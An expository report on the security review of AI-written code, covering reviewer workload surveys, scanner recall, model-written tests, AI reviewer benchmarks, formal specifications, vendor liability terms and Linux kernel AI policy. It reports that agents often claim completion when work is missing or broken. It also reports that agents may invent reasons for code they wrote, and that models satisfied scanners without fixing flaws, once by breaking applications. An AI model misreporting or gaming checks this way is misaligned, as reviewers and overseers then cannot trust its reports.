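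Practitioners usually begin with the number of changes to review. If a team of five developers submits ten pull requests a day and each takes half an hour to review, each developer spends an hour a day reviewing. If agents raise the number to 30, careful review takes each developer three hours. The team can accept this, leave some changes unread, or spend ten minutes on each, which brings review back to an hour per person. Practitioners describe the last choice as the most common, and they expect tired reviewers to start approving changes without really checking them.

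The second difficulty is that generated code is often tidy even when it is wrong. Reviewers may read more closely when they see clumsy names or inconsistent layout, which suggest carelessness, but tidy code lacks those signs. One practitioner remarked that login code "looks correct" to anyone who isn't deliberately thinking like an attacker. Reviewers who distrust AI code can compensate by reading every line, but this slows them down.

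The reviewer also lacks the author's reasons. If a colleague had written the profile function, the reviewer could ask why the identity came from the request. The colleague might explain that administrators need to edit other people's profiles, or might admit they hadn't thought about it, and either answer would help. When an agent wrote the line, the person who submitted it may not know there was a choice. The agent can give a reason if asked, but it may invent one to suit the code. The reviewer therefore has to work out what the code should do before judging whether it does so. Practitioners said this work was tedious, took longer and missed more problems.

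Agarwal and colleagues also suggest that developers may become worse at reviewing code even as it takes up more of their work. People learn to review partly by writing code and by reading other people's code carefully, so doing less of both could weaken the skill. This is plausible, but the practitioners' accounts don't test it.

Developers on public GitHub projects seem to have become more careful about reviewing agents' work before merging it. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests from agents had received no human review. Agarwal and colleagues found that by early 2026 this share had fallen towards about 14%, the steady rate for people's pull requests.

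For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the one who had started the agent. By comparison, 21.5% of people's pull requests had no independent reviewer. Agents' work gets less independent review than people's if the person who started the agent counts as the author, but more if that person counts as a reviewer. The records also can't show how carefully anyone read the code.

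### The effort of supervising agents

In August and September 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, about half of them daily. Respondents described both relief and strain.

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Agents reduced their workload | 83% |
| Line-by-line review could not keep up with generated code | 69% |
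| Understanding and reviewing code they had not written was very or extremely demanding | 59% |
| Large changes, or changes across several files, were hard to review | 55% |
| Problems in plausible-looking code were hard to spot | 51% |
| They sometimes approved code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long | 50% |
| They often met claims of completion when parts were missing or broken | 41% |

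Agents can reduce a developer's workload and still be demanding to supervise. Half of all respondents said that agents had reduced their workload and also rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. An agent can take over hours of routine typing and leave the developer with less work, but work that needs constant concentration. One respondent said that switching from writing code to reviewing it changed how fatigue felt over a long week.

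Half of respondents said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand, which is the clearest sign of how this strain could affect security. Those who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were somewhat more likely to report this. The correlation was only 0.24, though, and a survey taken at one time can't show which came first.

The most common way of reviewing generated code, reported by 63%, was to compare it with the requirements. This works badly when the requirements don't mention security or, as in the profile task, lead towards the flawed code. Fifty-six percent inspected the changed lines, but only 38% relied on automated tests and 21% on another developer.

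Agents also ask for permission to act, so developers have to check actions as well as code. Reviewing the finished code would not reveal, for example, a command that sent a password file to a stranger. Of the respondents, 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The rate was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, not significantly different from the 67% among everyone else. Only 20% kept or examined a log of what the agent had done.

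Respondents who knew about the dangers were no more cautious than others. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they heard about and how many requests they approved. Some quick approvals are sensible, since a developer doesn't need to study a familiar, harmless command every time.

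All these figures are people's impressions of their own work. Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 submissions, after rejecting many that were duplicates, failed attention checks or took too little time. The 41% is the share of people who said they often encountered false claims of completion, not the share of agents' reports that were false.

### What reviewers want before they approve

Reviewers say they hold AI-written changes to a different standard. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, asking the same questions about pull requests written by people and those written mainly by AI.

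| Answer | Written by people | Written mainly by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Their own reasoning through the critical cases is enough to approve | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are enough to approve | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| They block a change if they can't verify part of it in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| They approve such a change and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| They run or inspect tests to verify complicated logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
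| They rewrite some of the complicated logic to verify it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| They stop reviewing if it is unclear who owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Overall, 61.1% wanted more evidence for AI-written changes. They used tests more often but were less willing to treat them as sufficient evidence. An agent that misunderstands a task can write a test with the same misunderstanding. For the profile function, the test might send a request for user 123 and confirm that profile 123 changed. The test would pass, but the reviewer would still have to think of trying user 124.

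Respondents chose about three kinds of checks on average for both human-written and AI-written code, but they relied on different ones. Just over half said they would trust a human author's reasoning about complicated logic, while 15.0% said they would trust AI output that passed its tests. For AI-written code, they ranked running the code themselves higher, and reading the description and writing feedback lower.

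Of the 158 people who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project and 29.7% mentioned unclear intent. One wrote that there was "no author intent to appeal to", so the reviewer had to make sense of anything odd alone. Only 9.5% mentioned security, safety or legal compliance. As on Reddit and in the Gemini sessions, security was rarely the first thing people mentioned.

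When asked what they wanted to see at the start of a review, 35.6% of respondents chose a summary of which parts were AI-generated and which a person had edited, compared with 11.7% for human-written changes. A third wanted the submitter to state, "I can explain and maintain this change". Rahman and colleagues add that neither the summary nor the statement is evidence that the code works. They distinguish checks that the submitter supplies before the review from checks that the reviewer has to reconstruct during it. A submitter could write, for example, "I logged in as user 124, tried to edit profile 123, and the server refused." A reviewer can repeat that test in a minute without first having to think of the attack.

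The 43.9% who would block an uncertain change seem stricter than the respondents in the survey by Wu and colleagues, half of whom sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand. But Rahman and colleagues asked what people typically do with a submitted pull request, while Wu and colleagues asked whether people ever approve code from an agent that they don't fully understand. Placing the questions about people and AI side by side may also have encouraged respondents to report a contrast.

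There is less sign of a stricter standard in how developers behave. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code change. Labelling the change as AI-written or human-written had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. A real review involves more than a label, but this result is a reason not to assume that reviewers apply the standards they state.

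### How much time checking takes

Wu and colleagues cite an early study of Copilot in which programmers spent about a fifth of their time verifying suggestions. That figure is a poor guide to current work because Copilot completed short pieces of code at the time, whereas an agent may now change dozens of files.

In a later measurement, from June 2025, *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* timed programmers who use software that reads the screen aloud. Reviewing the assistant's responses took an average of 11.73 minutes, longer than any other activity. That was 19% of the whole session, 27% of the time spent on programming activities, and 31% of the human effort within that programming time. The 19% figure is close to the early Copilot result, but listening to code takes a different amount of time from looking at it, so none of these percentages is a safe estimate for other developers.

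Time spent watching an agent may not count as reviewing. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) observed developers using the coding agent in the editor Cursor. They could have done other work while the agent ran, but they followed it live for 84% of their prompts. They also read its explanations or the changed code after 75% of its responses.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), researchers labelled developers' activities in screen recordings of 74 tasks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share reviewing the AI's output, writing prompts and waiting. Across the full experiment, tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster. The tools are now old, and current agents may well save time. The developers' mistake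 about speed matters more here than the slowdown, because it shows that people can misjudge how AI affects their own working time. They may also be misjudging it when they report a lighter workload.

More recent evidence consists mostly of such reports. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice, and by the second survey 82% said they spent less time writing code. The average answer indicated a fall in time spent on every one of six tasks except reviewing. Reviewing could therefore take up a larger share of the working day even if the hours spent on it stayed the same. For example, a developer who writes for five hours and reviews for two spends 29% of that time reviewing. If writing falls to two hours, the share rises to 50%.

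Individual accounts differed on whether checking had increased or decreased. One participant spent more time asking whether code was correct, maintainable and secure. Another checked facts less cautiously than they had six months earlier.

Developers also read a good deal of code that they never use. In the real sessions recorded by *SWE-chat* (2026), 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the users' saved changes. The agent rewrote the rest or the user discarded it. In "vibe coding" sessions, in which users leave the programming to the agent, users kept 65.0% of the code, but that figure doesn't measure whether they had read it.

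Some of the checking falls on people who never chose to use the tool. In the case study *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 55% of 299 respondents reported handling material from colleagues, not necessarily code, that they suspected was AI-generated, spending an average of 1.6 hours a week on it. The survey's question about hours saved covered only each person's own tool, so it excluded this time. Among technical staff who used agents, 51% reported a lower mental load and 31% a higher one.

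None of these measurements separates checking for security from checking whether the code works.

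## What automated checks catch and miss

Developers can automate some of this checking, but each method still needs a person. They can put security requirements in the prompt, run a scanner, have a model write tests, send the change to an AI reviewer, or ask for a mathematical proof.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security instructions | A list of required protections | Code that may include them | Write the list and check that the code follows it |
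| Static analysis | Code and a set of rules | Warnings about particular lines | Judge the warnings and look for flaws that no rule describes |
| Generated tests | A task description, the code, or both | Tests with expected results | Decide whether the expected results are right |
| AI review | A change and the project around it | Written findings | Confirm each diagnosis |
| Formal proof | Code and an exact specification | A proof, or a failure to find one | Decide whether the specification says the right thing |

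### Security instructions in the prompt

Asking for secure code takes little effort, and *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) tested how much it helps. Two coding agents, Claude Code running Opus 4.8 and Codex CLI running GPT-5.5, each built 100 web applications twice, once from a plain description and once from the same description plus a paragraph of security requirements. The requirements included hashing passwords with bcrypt or Argon2, keeping secrets out of the code, and letting users act only on their own resources. The same set of scanners then examined all 400 applications.

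With the extra paragraph, the average number of findings per application fell from about 20 to between 13 and 14 for both agents. The most serious findings followed a different pattern.

| High-severity findings | Without the paragraph | With it |
|---|---|---|
| In the application's own code | 103 | 54 |
| In packages the application depends on | 198 | 344 |
| Total | 301 | 398 |

The agents met many of the requirements by installing more software. The average application listed about three packages without the paragraph and more than six with it, and some of those packages depended on others with known vulnerabilities. Some of the additions were unnecessary. Andročec compared 38 pairs of applications whose descriptions mentioned no users or accounts. Login or session packages appeared in 36 of the versions built with the paragraph and 17 of those built without it.

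The number of high-severity warnings varied greatly with the choice of package. Among the applications built in Node.js with the paragraph, 67 used at least one of three packages that bring in a long chain of installation tools, and those applications averaged 5.1 high-severity warnings each. Another 12 used only alternatives that do the same job without those tools, and had none. Naming the safer packages in the prompt might therefore avoid most of the new warnings, but the agents chose the packages themselves and 12 applications is a small group.

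A fall in reported findings is weaker evidence of better security than a fall in vulnerabilities would be. Nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit any of the findings, and a missing web header counts the same as an SQL injection. Most of the improvement came from headers, cookie settings and similar defaults. A shop's website could drop from 20 findings to 13 by correcting seven such settings while still showing customers each other's invoices. Scanners of this kind have no information about who owns which invoice, so the experiment can't show whether the agents followed the instruction about users' own resources.

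The same caution applies to the rise in package warnings. Warnings per listed package stayed about the same, so the total rose mostly because there were more packages to check. An application may also never use the vulnerable part of a package.

The paragraph cut findings by roughly 40% in the simpler applications and by 26% to 30% in the more complex ones, although the difference is uncertain. It probably works best when an agent is choosing the defaults for a new application. Andročec contrasts this with SusVibes, where the tasks change existing projects and even hints about the vulnerability did not solve the problem. When Mousavi and colleagues added a review request to Copilot conversations, Copilot likewise fixed some flaws and did not mention others. Someone also has to check that the code meets the requirements.

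### Static analysis

A scanner can do some of that checking. Its usefulness depends on its recall (the share of real flaws it finds) and its precision (the share of its warnings that are correct).

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) measured what two widely used scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, catch and miss. Reviewers read 1,080 Python programs that GPT-4o had written for security-sensitive tasks and judged about 421 (39%) to be vulnerable. The last three rows of this table are calculated from the percentages above them.

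| | CodeQL | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 34% | 54% |
| Precision | 67% | 52% |
| Vulnerable programs caught | about 143 | about 227 |
| Vulnerable programs missed | about 278 | about 194 |
| Secure programs flagged | about 70 | about 210 |

Semgrep passed 60% of the programs as secure, and the reviewers judged 61% secure. These totals were close because Semgrep's misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out, but it was wrong about 400 or so individual programs. A study that uses a scanner to estimate how much code is insecure can therefore get the total right by luck. Counting only programs that both scanners flagged raised precision to 76% but lowered recall to 30%. The reviewers looked for one type of flaw in each program, so a program they called secure could still have had a different one.

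One program that both scanners passed was supposed to redirect visitors only to pages on `example.com`. A simplified check with the same weakness looks like this:

```python
if re.match(r"https://example\.com", url):
    return redirect(url)
```

The address `https://example.com@evil.com` passes the check because it starts with the right text, but a browser treats everything between the slashes and the `@` as a username and goes to `evil.com`. GPT-4o often presented the original code as secure. It found and fixed the problem when the researchers gave it a cue such as "open redirect risks", but a developer could give that cue only after thinking of the danger.

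Recall can be much lower than 34%. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues ran Semgrep and Bandit, a Python scanner, on programs from three models (*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, 2026). On SecEvalPlus, a benchmark with many flaws that have no recognisable pattern in the code, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed a security test. The scanners flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of those insecure programs. On RiskyPy, whose designers chose tasks that tend to set off scanners, recall was between 80% and 94%, but the scanners flagged at least three-quarters of all working programs, including many that were secure.

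A warning is useful only if flagged programs are insecure more often than others. On the Python tasks from BaxBench, real exploits succeeded against 41.0% of all working applications written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, and against 38.6% of those a scanner flagged. A developer who used the warnings to choose which of these applications to inspect would have done no better than picking at random.

Other tests found exploitable flaws in code that had passed a scan. Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, took 654 Python files in which neither Bandit nor Semgrep had reported anything. An AI model looked for possible flaws and tried to exploit each one in an isolated container. It fully or partly succeeded in 95 files, about one in seven. Predictable random numbers and password hashes that are too quick to compute were among the most frequently confirmed flaws, and neither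 scanner had rules that caught them. The files came from collections of security-sensitive or deliberately vulnerable code, so the share would probably be lower in everyday programs. But the model could also have missed flaws, and it judged for itself whether its exploits had worked.

Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, ran Semgrep on 675 security-related pull requests from coding agents and found new warnings in 104 of them. The lack of new warnings in the other 571 doesn't show that they are safe. The choice of scanner can also reverse a result. In *LLM-CSEC* (2025), when models were asked for secure C and C++ code, CodeQL found fewer types of weakness (29 instead of 37), but another scanner, Snyk Code, found more (12 instead of 10).

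### Letting a model act on the warnings

A coding agent can read the warnings and repair its own code, which would spare the developer from judging each one. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, built such a loop and tested it with four Claude models on 26 Python tasks. A second model reviewed the first draft, and the model that wrote it then revised it. On average, this cut scanner findings by 42%, or by 57% when the writing model also saw the scanners' warnings. However, 15% to 22% of the repairs introduced a type of finding that the code did not have before. Surikov counted only findings, so a repair that broke the program could still count as a success.

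Lunghi and colleagues tested for that by checking security separately from the scanners. On RiskyPy, feeding warnings to the models significantly raised the share of working programs with no warnings in all 12 comparisons. The benchmark's own security judge, another language model, confirmed a significant gain in only two. Its verdicts are uncertain too, since two human experts who labelled a sample of the programs agreed with each other only 66% of the time. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that models often satisfy the scanner without making the program secure.

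A mistaken warning can also lead a model to break working code. The BaxBench tasks require an application to accept connections from other machines, and a Semgrep rule warns against the setting that allows this. The researchers told the models to put the task first, but the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases. Neither users nor the benchmark's exploits could then reach the applications, so fewer attacks succeeded even though the code was no more secure.

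The approach did help the strongest model on suitable tasks. When DeepSeek-V4.1-flash received scanner warnings as it wrote, the share of its RiskyPy programs that were both working and secure rose from 52.5% to 64.4%. Asking the same model to criticise and revise its own code without a scanner gave 63.5%, but used about 18 times as much output as the plain request, compared with 1.7 times for the warnings. In this case, the scanner mainly reduced the amount of output needed for a similar improvement.

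### When one model writes the code and its tests

A test needs an expected result, and a model that has just written faulty code may base that result on the fault.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives an example from a widely used Java library. One function should treat two pieces of text as equal whenever they contain the same characters, even if the program stores them as different types of object. A faulty version treated `"abc"` stored as one type as unequal to `"abc"` stored as another. A model that was shown this version wrote a test that requires the result "not equal", so the faulty code passes. If someone later fixes the code, the test will fail and the fix will look like the mistake.

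In one study, models wrote tests for 318 Java methods with real bugs. When the models were given the buggy code, 3.84% of their tests required the wrong behaviour and 2.98% exposed the bug. When they were given the repaired code instead, the figures were 0.46% and 8.51%. Most of the remaining tests that ran successfully checked behaviour that the bug didn't affect. The models that wrote the most useful tests from correct code also tended to write the most misleading ones from buggy code.

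Nobody has the repaired code in advance, so the practical remedy is to hide the code being tested from whoever writes the tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) compared tests that five models wrote in the same conversation as the faulty code with tests they wrote in a new conversation, given only the task description. Zhao and colleagues had only code, so they asked a model to describe what it was meant to do, then removed the code and generated tests from the description.

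| Share of faults that the tests exposed | Tests written with the faulty code in view | Tests written from a description |
|---|---|---|
| Konstantinou and colleagues, Python tasks | 14% | 25% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Java methods | 14% | 23% |

The two experiments used different languages and kinds of bug, so the close match between their results is partly a coincidence, but the direction is consistent. Writing tests separately helped a good deal but still left at least three-quarters of the faults undetected. Konstantinou and colleagues had removed the most obvious faults beforehand, so the tests would catch a larger share of typical mistakes. Asking the model to reason step by step or verify its own tests did not close the gap, and the amount of code the tests ran did not explain it. In the single-conversation method, the tests ran at least 95% of the lines on average, so high coverage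 gives little assurance that tests will catch faults.

Generated tests can also catch more bugs than human-written ones. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), tests from a model with extra context caught 69% of 29 real Python bugs, compared with 17.2% for existing human-written tests. The human tests were general-purpose, while the generated tests were meant for when someone is fixing a bug and more is known about what went wrong. The result is therefore good evidence for using models to stop old bugs from returning, but weaker evidence that they can find unknown ones.

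All three studies concern ordinary bugs. Separating the tests from the code helps only with requirements in the description. For the invoice page, the developer still has to add to the description that no customer may open anyone else's invoice, and then check that a test expects a refusal. Even a large set of generated tests may be a poor guide to how software performs in real use. The rebuilt Linux utility `make` passed its agents' tests before it could build most real software.

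### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer reads a proposed change, explores the surrounding project and describes any problems it finds, without needing a rule or an expected result for every flaw. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on SecPRBench, a set of 265 real code changes from nine projects, including the Firefox browser, the encryption library OpenSSL and the database SQLite.

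Most earlier benchmarks took a security fix and reversed it to create a vulnerable change, which points the reviewer straight at the faulty lines. SecPRBench instead uses the changes that developers originally made, including any unrelated edits. The researchers built each case in four steps:

1. They collected publicly reported vulnerabilities whose fixes dated from January 2025 to June 2026.
2. An AI agent traced each fix back through the project's history to the change that had introduced the flaw.
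3. Where possible, they ran the same attack on the code before the change, after it, and after the repair. The attack had to work only on the middle version. This confirmed 217 cases, sometimes with other evidence in place of a full run, and people decided the other 48.
4. They made a second version of each change with the repair included, to see how reviewers responded once the flaw was gone.

Seven of the 265 changes were failed attempts to fix an existing flaw. In SQLite, for example, a developer added a check that 30 bytes of data remained before the program read 46 bytes.

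Each reviewing agent received the change, its description and the project's code, but no history, web access or hint about the flaw. A typical change touched four files and 173 lines. Claude Opus 5.5 then judged the agents' reports. A report got credit only if it explained what triggers the flaw, which operation becomes unsafe and which protection is missing, so naming the right line was not enough.

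| Model | Flaws found, of 265 | Recall | Findings per change | Estimated cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 | 78.1% | 3.1 | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 | 76.2% | 3.1 | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 | 74.7% | 3.6 | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 | 74.0% | 2.6 | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 | 59.2% | 2.2 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 | 55.8% | 1.7 | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 luna | 147 | 55.5% | 1.6 | $0.02 |
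| MiniMax M3 | 86 | 32.5% | 2.2 | $3.33 |

The differences among the top four are small enough to be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 was both one of the models tested and the judge, but replacing it as judge with an older Claude model changed the verdict on only seven of Opus 5.5's reviews. The two judges agreed on 96.9% of all reports that contained findings. The researchers examined 25 of the judges' disagreements by hand and sided with Opus 5.5 in 21.

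These results are impressive, given that the projects' own developers had missed the flaws. All the changes had entered the main code before anyone reported the problem, so the set excludes flaws that human reviewers caught before merging.

In 68% of the misses, the agent reported something in a file that contained the flaw but described a different mechanism. One case was a nine-line change to curl, a data transfer program. The change left a request pointing to text in memory that curl releases when the connection closes, so the request could later read memory that holds something else. All eight agents reported a problem in the right file, but four called it a leak, meaning memory that the program never releases, and the three GPT agents called the line a logic error.

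A wrong diagnosis can still help an expert if it points to the right file. But a developer who can't judge memory errors would have no reason to doubt the explanation, and may repair a leak that doesn't exist while leaving the real flaw in place. A benchmark that checked only the location of the flaw would have counted these reports as successes.

On average, the agents found 73% of memory-safety flaws but only about half of logic errors. They found 70% of flaws that involved a single file and 38% of those that involved five or more. The lower figures may be more relevant to access checks, which often depend on rules spread over several parts of a program, but SecPRBench doesn't measure those checks separately.

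### Two security add-ons with opposite effects

Yang and colleagues also tested two sets of tools and instructions designed for security review. Each used the same model as one of the ordinary reviewers.

On SecPRBench, OpenAI's Codex Security lowered the recall of GPT-5.6 sol from 55.8% to 47.5%, at about five times the cost. GPT-5.6 sol missed 31 flaws with the add-on that it found without it, and in 21 of those cases the add-on returned no findings at all. Reporting fewer findings could be an advantage in everyday use, where most changes contain no vulnerability and each false alarm wastes somebody's time. The benchmark can't show whether it is, because the researchers did not measure how many findings were false.

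Anthropic's Defending Code raised the recall of Claude Opus 5.5 from 73.8% to 81.5% on the 260 changes for which it completed both versions. It found all ten flaws that depended on the timing of simultaneous operations, while no ordinary reviewer found more than six. It produced 8.4 findings per change, compared with 2.5 for Opus 5.5 alone, at about ten times the median cost. Six of the flaws it found were missed by every ordinary reviewer, but each of those correct diagnoses came in a report with 14 to 32 findings, and a developer would have had to read and believe the right one.

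Even an ordinary reviewer can give developers a lot to read after the code has been repaired. Grok 4.6 averaged 3.0 findings per change after the repair, hardly fewer than the 3.1 before it. Someone has to check those findings, because they may include other real problems as well as false alarms.

### How many flaws would remain

Suppose a company reviews 1,000 changes, 50 of which each contain one vulnerability, and the AI reviewers perform as they did on SecPRBench. The number of flaws left undetected is the number present multiplied by the share that the reviewer misses:

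- With Grok 4.6: 50 × (1 − 0.781) ≈ 11
- With MiniMax M3: 50 × (1 − 0.325) ≈ 34

If Grok 4.6 also produced three findings for each change, the company would have about 3,000 findings to sort through, of which 39 would correctly explain one of the 50 flaws. The model may well produce fewer findings for ordinary changes, so 3,000 is only an illustration.

A second reviewer might seem to solve the problem. The top four models each missed about a quarter of the flaws. If their mistakes were independent, like separate coin tosses, the chance that all four would miss the same flaw would be the product of their individual miss rates:

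0.219 × 0.238 × 0.253 × 0.260 ≈ 0.0034

If the four models' errors were independent, all four would be expected to miss about one of the 265 flaws, but they missed 24. The other four models found only one of those, leaving 23 that all eight missed. Because the models' errors overlap heavily, agreement among several AI reviewers that a change is safe is much weaker evidence than it appears.

Adding reviewers helps at first. Grok 4.6 missed 58 flaws alone and 27 when combined with GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3. In the company's case, using all four leading models would leave four or five of the 50 flaws undetected instead of 11, but it would also produce about 12 findings per change, many of them probably duplicates. The models' misses may overlap because some flaws are hard to find, because the models share training data, or because the judge's criteria were too strict.

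None of this gives a rate for AI-written code. The flaws come from large C, C++ and Rust projects, where someone later discovered and published them, and every change in the main test contained one. A small web application written by an agent may have simpler flaws that are easier to find, or it may lack an access rule that nobody wrote down, which leaves the reviewer with nothing to compare the code with.

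### Formal proof

A proof could remove the doubt about missed cases, because it shows that the code meets its specification for every possible input. If the proof checker is sound, it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the code and the proof, or how confidently they explained it.

The function that let any user rewrite a stranger's profile shows what would be left to do. Here are two possible specifications for it:

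- The function changes a profile only if the profile's number equals the `user_id` in the *request*.
- The function changes a profile only if the profile's number equals the `user_id` in the *session*.

The flawed function meets the first specification for every possible request. It changes only the profile whose number is in the request, so a proof would succeed, even though an attacker can put any number there. It fails the second specification because the number in the server's record of who has logged in may differ from the one in the request. The two specifications differ by one word, and the proof checker cannot determine which one the developer should choose.

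Even the second version is incomplete. A function that never changes any profile would meet it, so the specification must also require that users can update their own. If administrators need to correct other people's profiles, the specification is too strict. Whether they do depends on how the organisation works, which isn't recorded in the code. The proof would also have to assume that the login system creates each session correctly, or cover that system as well.

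A model can draft the specification, but if it works from the code, it may copy the code's mistakes. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives some evidence of this. They told the models that the code might be faulty and asked them to describe only its intended behaviour. Tests written from those descriptions still required the wrong behaviour at least once for an average of 48 of the 318 methods, compared with 62 when the models saw the code itself. The descriptions were in ordinary language, but a formal specification drawn from the same code could preserve the same errors, and a proof would then show only that the faulty code meets the faulty specification.

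A two-line specification is much less work to read than a thousand lines of code, and a reviewer can discuss it with people who don't program. But the reviewer needs to know that the sender of a request controls the numbers in it.

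## Who is held responsible for insecure generated code

Someone has to decide whether a specification is right, or think to test whether a customer can open another customer's invoice by entering its number. Companies that sell coding assistants make their users responsible for this work by contract. Software projects assign it to whoever submits the code, and European law assigns it to whoever sells the finished product. Whoever is responsible for a flaw under these rules may still have little chance of finding it.

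### Toolmakers' terms and documentation

Under GitHub's terms of service, in force since 27 April 2026, Copilot users are responsible for "reviewing, testing, and validating any Output before use". GitHub doesn't guarantee that the output is free of errors or vulnerabilities. Users also agree to indemnify GitHub, which means covering its costs if generated code they put into a product leads to a claim. The terms set no standard for how much testing is enough.

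Companies that buy Copilot Business or Enterprise have separate contracts. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes an older one under which customers keep "all responsibility for Your Code", including any Copilot suggestions in it. GitHub now lists that document as an archive for licences bought directly before 5 March 2026 and has different terms for its generative AI services. But GitHub's page of additional product terms still refers Business and Enterprise customers to the Copilot-specific terms, so a customer may have to work out which contract applies.

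The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement makes the customer "solely responsible" for using the output and for judging whether it is accurate and suitable. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, contain a single sentence on code generation, which warns that the code may be subject to other people's licences but doesn't mention vulnerabilities. A separate clause on agentic features makes users responsible for "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences".

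Individuals who accept Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, effective since October 2025, agree that they should not rely on output without independently confirming its accuracy. They also acknowledge that output can be wrong even when its detail makes it look accurate. These terms cover Claude Code when used through Anthropic's Free, Pro or Max plans.

All three companies also limit what they would pay if something went wrong.

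| Agreement | What the user has to do | Limit on the company's liability |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, individual users | Review, test and validate output | Excludes lost profits, lost data and indirect losses |
| OpenAI, businesses | Evaluate accuracy and suitability | Usually the customer's payments over the previous 12 months |
| Anthropic, individual users | Confirm accuracy independently | The customer's payments over the previous six months, or $100 if that is more |

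A developer who pays Anthropic $20 a month could recover at most $120, however much damage a flaw caused. For a company that pays OpenAI $2,000 a month, the usual limit would be $24,000. OpenAI's limit protects the customer too, but it doesn't apply to indemnities. If a third party sued OpenAI over the customer's application, the customer could owe much more than $24,000. Local law may override some of these limits, as Anthropic acknowledges in its terms.

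OpenAI promises to cover its API and enterprise customers against claims that output infringes someone's intellectual property, with exceptions such as output the customer has modified. It makes no similar promise about vulnerabilities. A reasonable explanation for part of this difference is that OpenAI chose the training data, which customers can't inspect, but knows nothing about the shop that sets the rule on who may open an invoice. This explanation works less well for the Java client that skips the server-name check, because almost any program that connects to a server by name needs that check.

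In its *Application card* for Copilot agents, GitHub makes users responsible for reviewing and validating the cloud agent's work, but it also warns that people accept wrong output "mainly because mistakes in AI outputs may be hard to detect".

According to the card, responsible AI is a "shared commitment", and GitHub does some of the checking. Its cloud agent automatically scans new code with CodeQL, looks for exposed passwords and keys, and checks packages for known vulnerabilities. It then tries to fix any problems it finds. Developers don't need to know about static analysis to get these checks. But CodeQL misses many flaws, so developers still have to review code that passes the scan.

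GitHub also records who started each task. It lists Copilot as the author of a change and the person who requested it as co-author, with a link to the session log. The log could help a reviewer find out why the agent wrote a particular line, but someone first has to notice that the line needs explaining.

In its documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic makes users responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approving them. Claude Code also has a mode that approves file edits automatically. A developer who turns this on can still read the changes afterwards, but no longer has to approve each one first.

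Anthropic's *Catch security issues as Claude writes code* describes a plugin that makes Claude review its own changes for common vulnerabilities and fix them in the same session. The plugin needs no further attention once a developer has installed it. But developers who don't suspect a problem have little reason to install it, and they may need it most.

### Open-source projects and their maintainers

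An open-source project can limit its exposure by refusing code, though not by selling subscriptions on favourable terms. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, now has a written policy on AI contributions, which shipped with version 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* requires the person who submits AI-generated code to review all of it and take full responsibility for it. That person must also add the "Signed-off-by" line, which an AI agent may not do. The line certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence, but it is not evidence that anyone has looked for vulnerabilities. It's FOSS reports that contributors should also add an "Assisted-by" tag if they had AI help, but maintainers have to rely largely on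 their honesty.

The kernel's rules are more demanding when someone uses an assistant to find and fix bugs:

1. For any bug that isn't trivial, the assistant tries to write a reproducer, which is a small test that makes the bug happen. If the bug turns out not to be real, the work stops there.
2. The assistant writes a fix and checks it with the reproducer or by repeating the whole analysis. It drops any fix that doesn't work.
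3. It states openly what it could not build, test or reproduce.
4. It consults the kernel's threat model to decide whether the bug is a vulnerability, and a person reviews that judgement.
5. The person sends the report. The assistant must never send anything itself.

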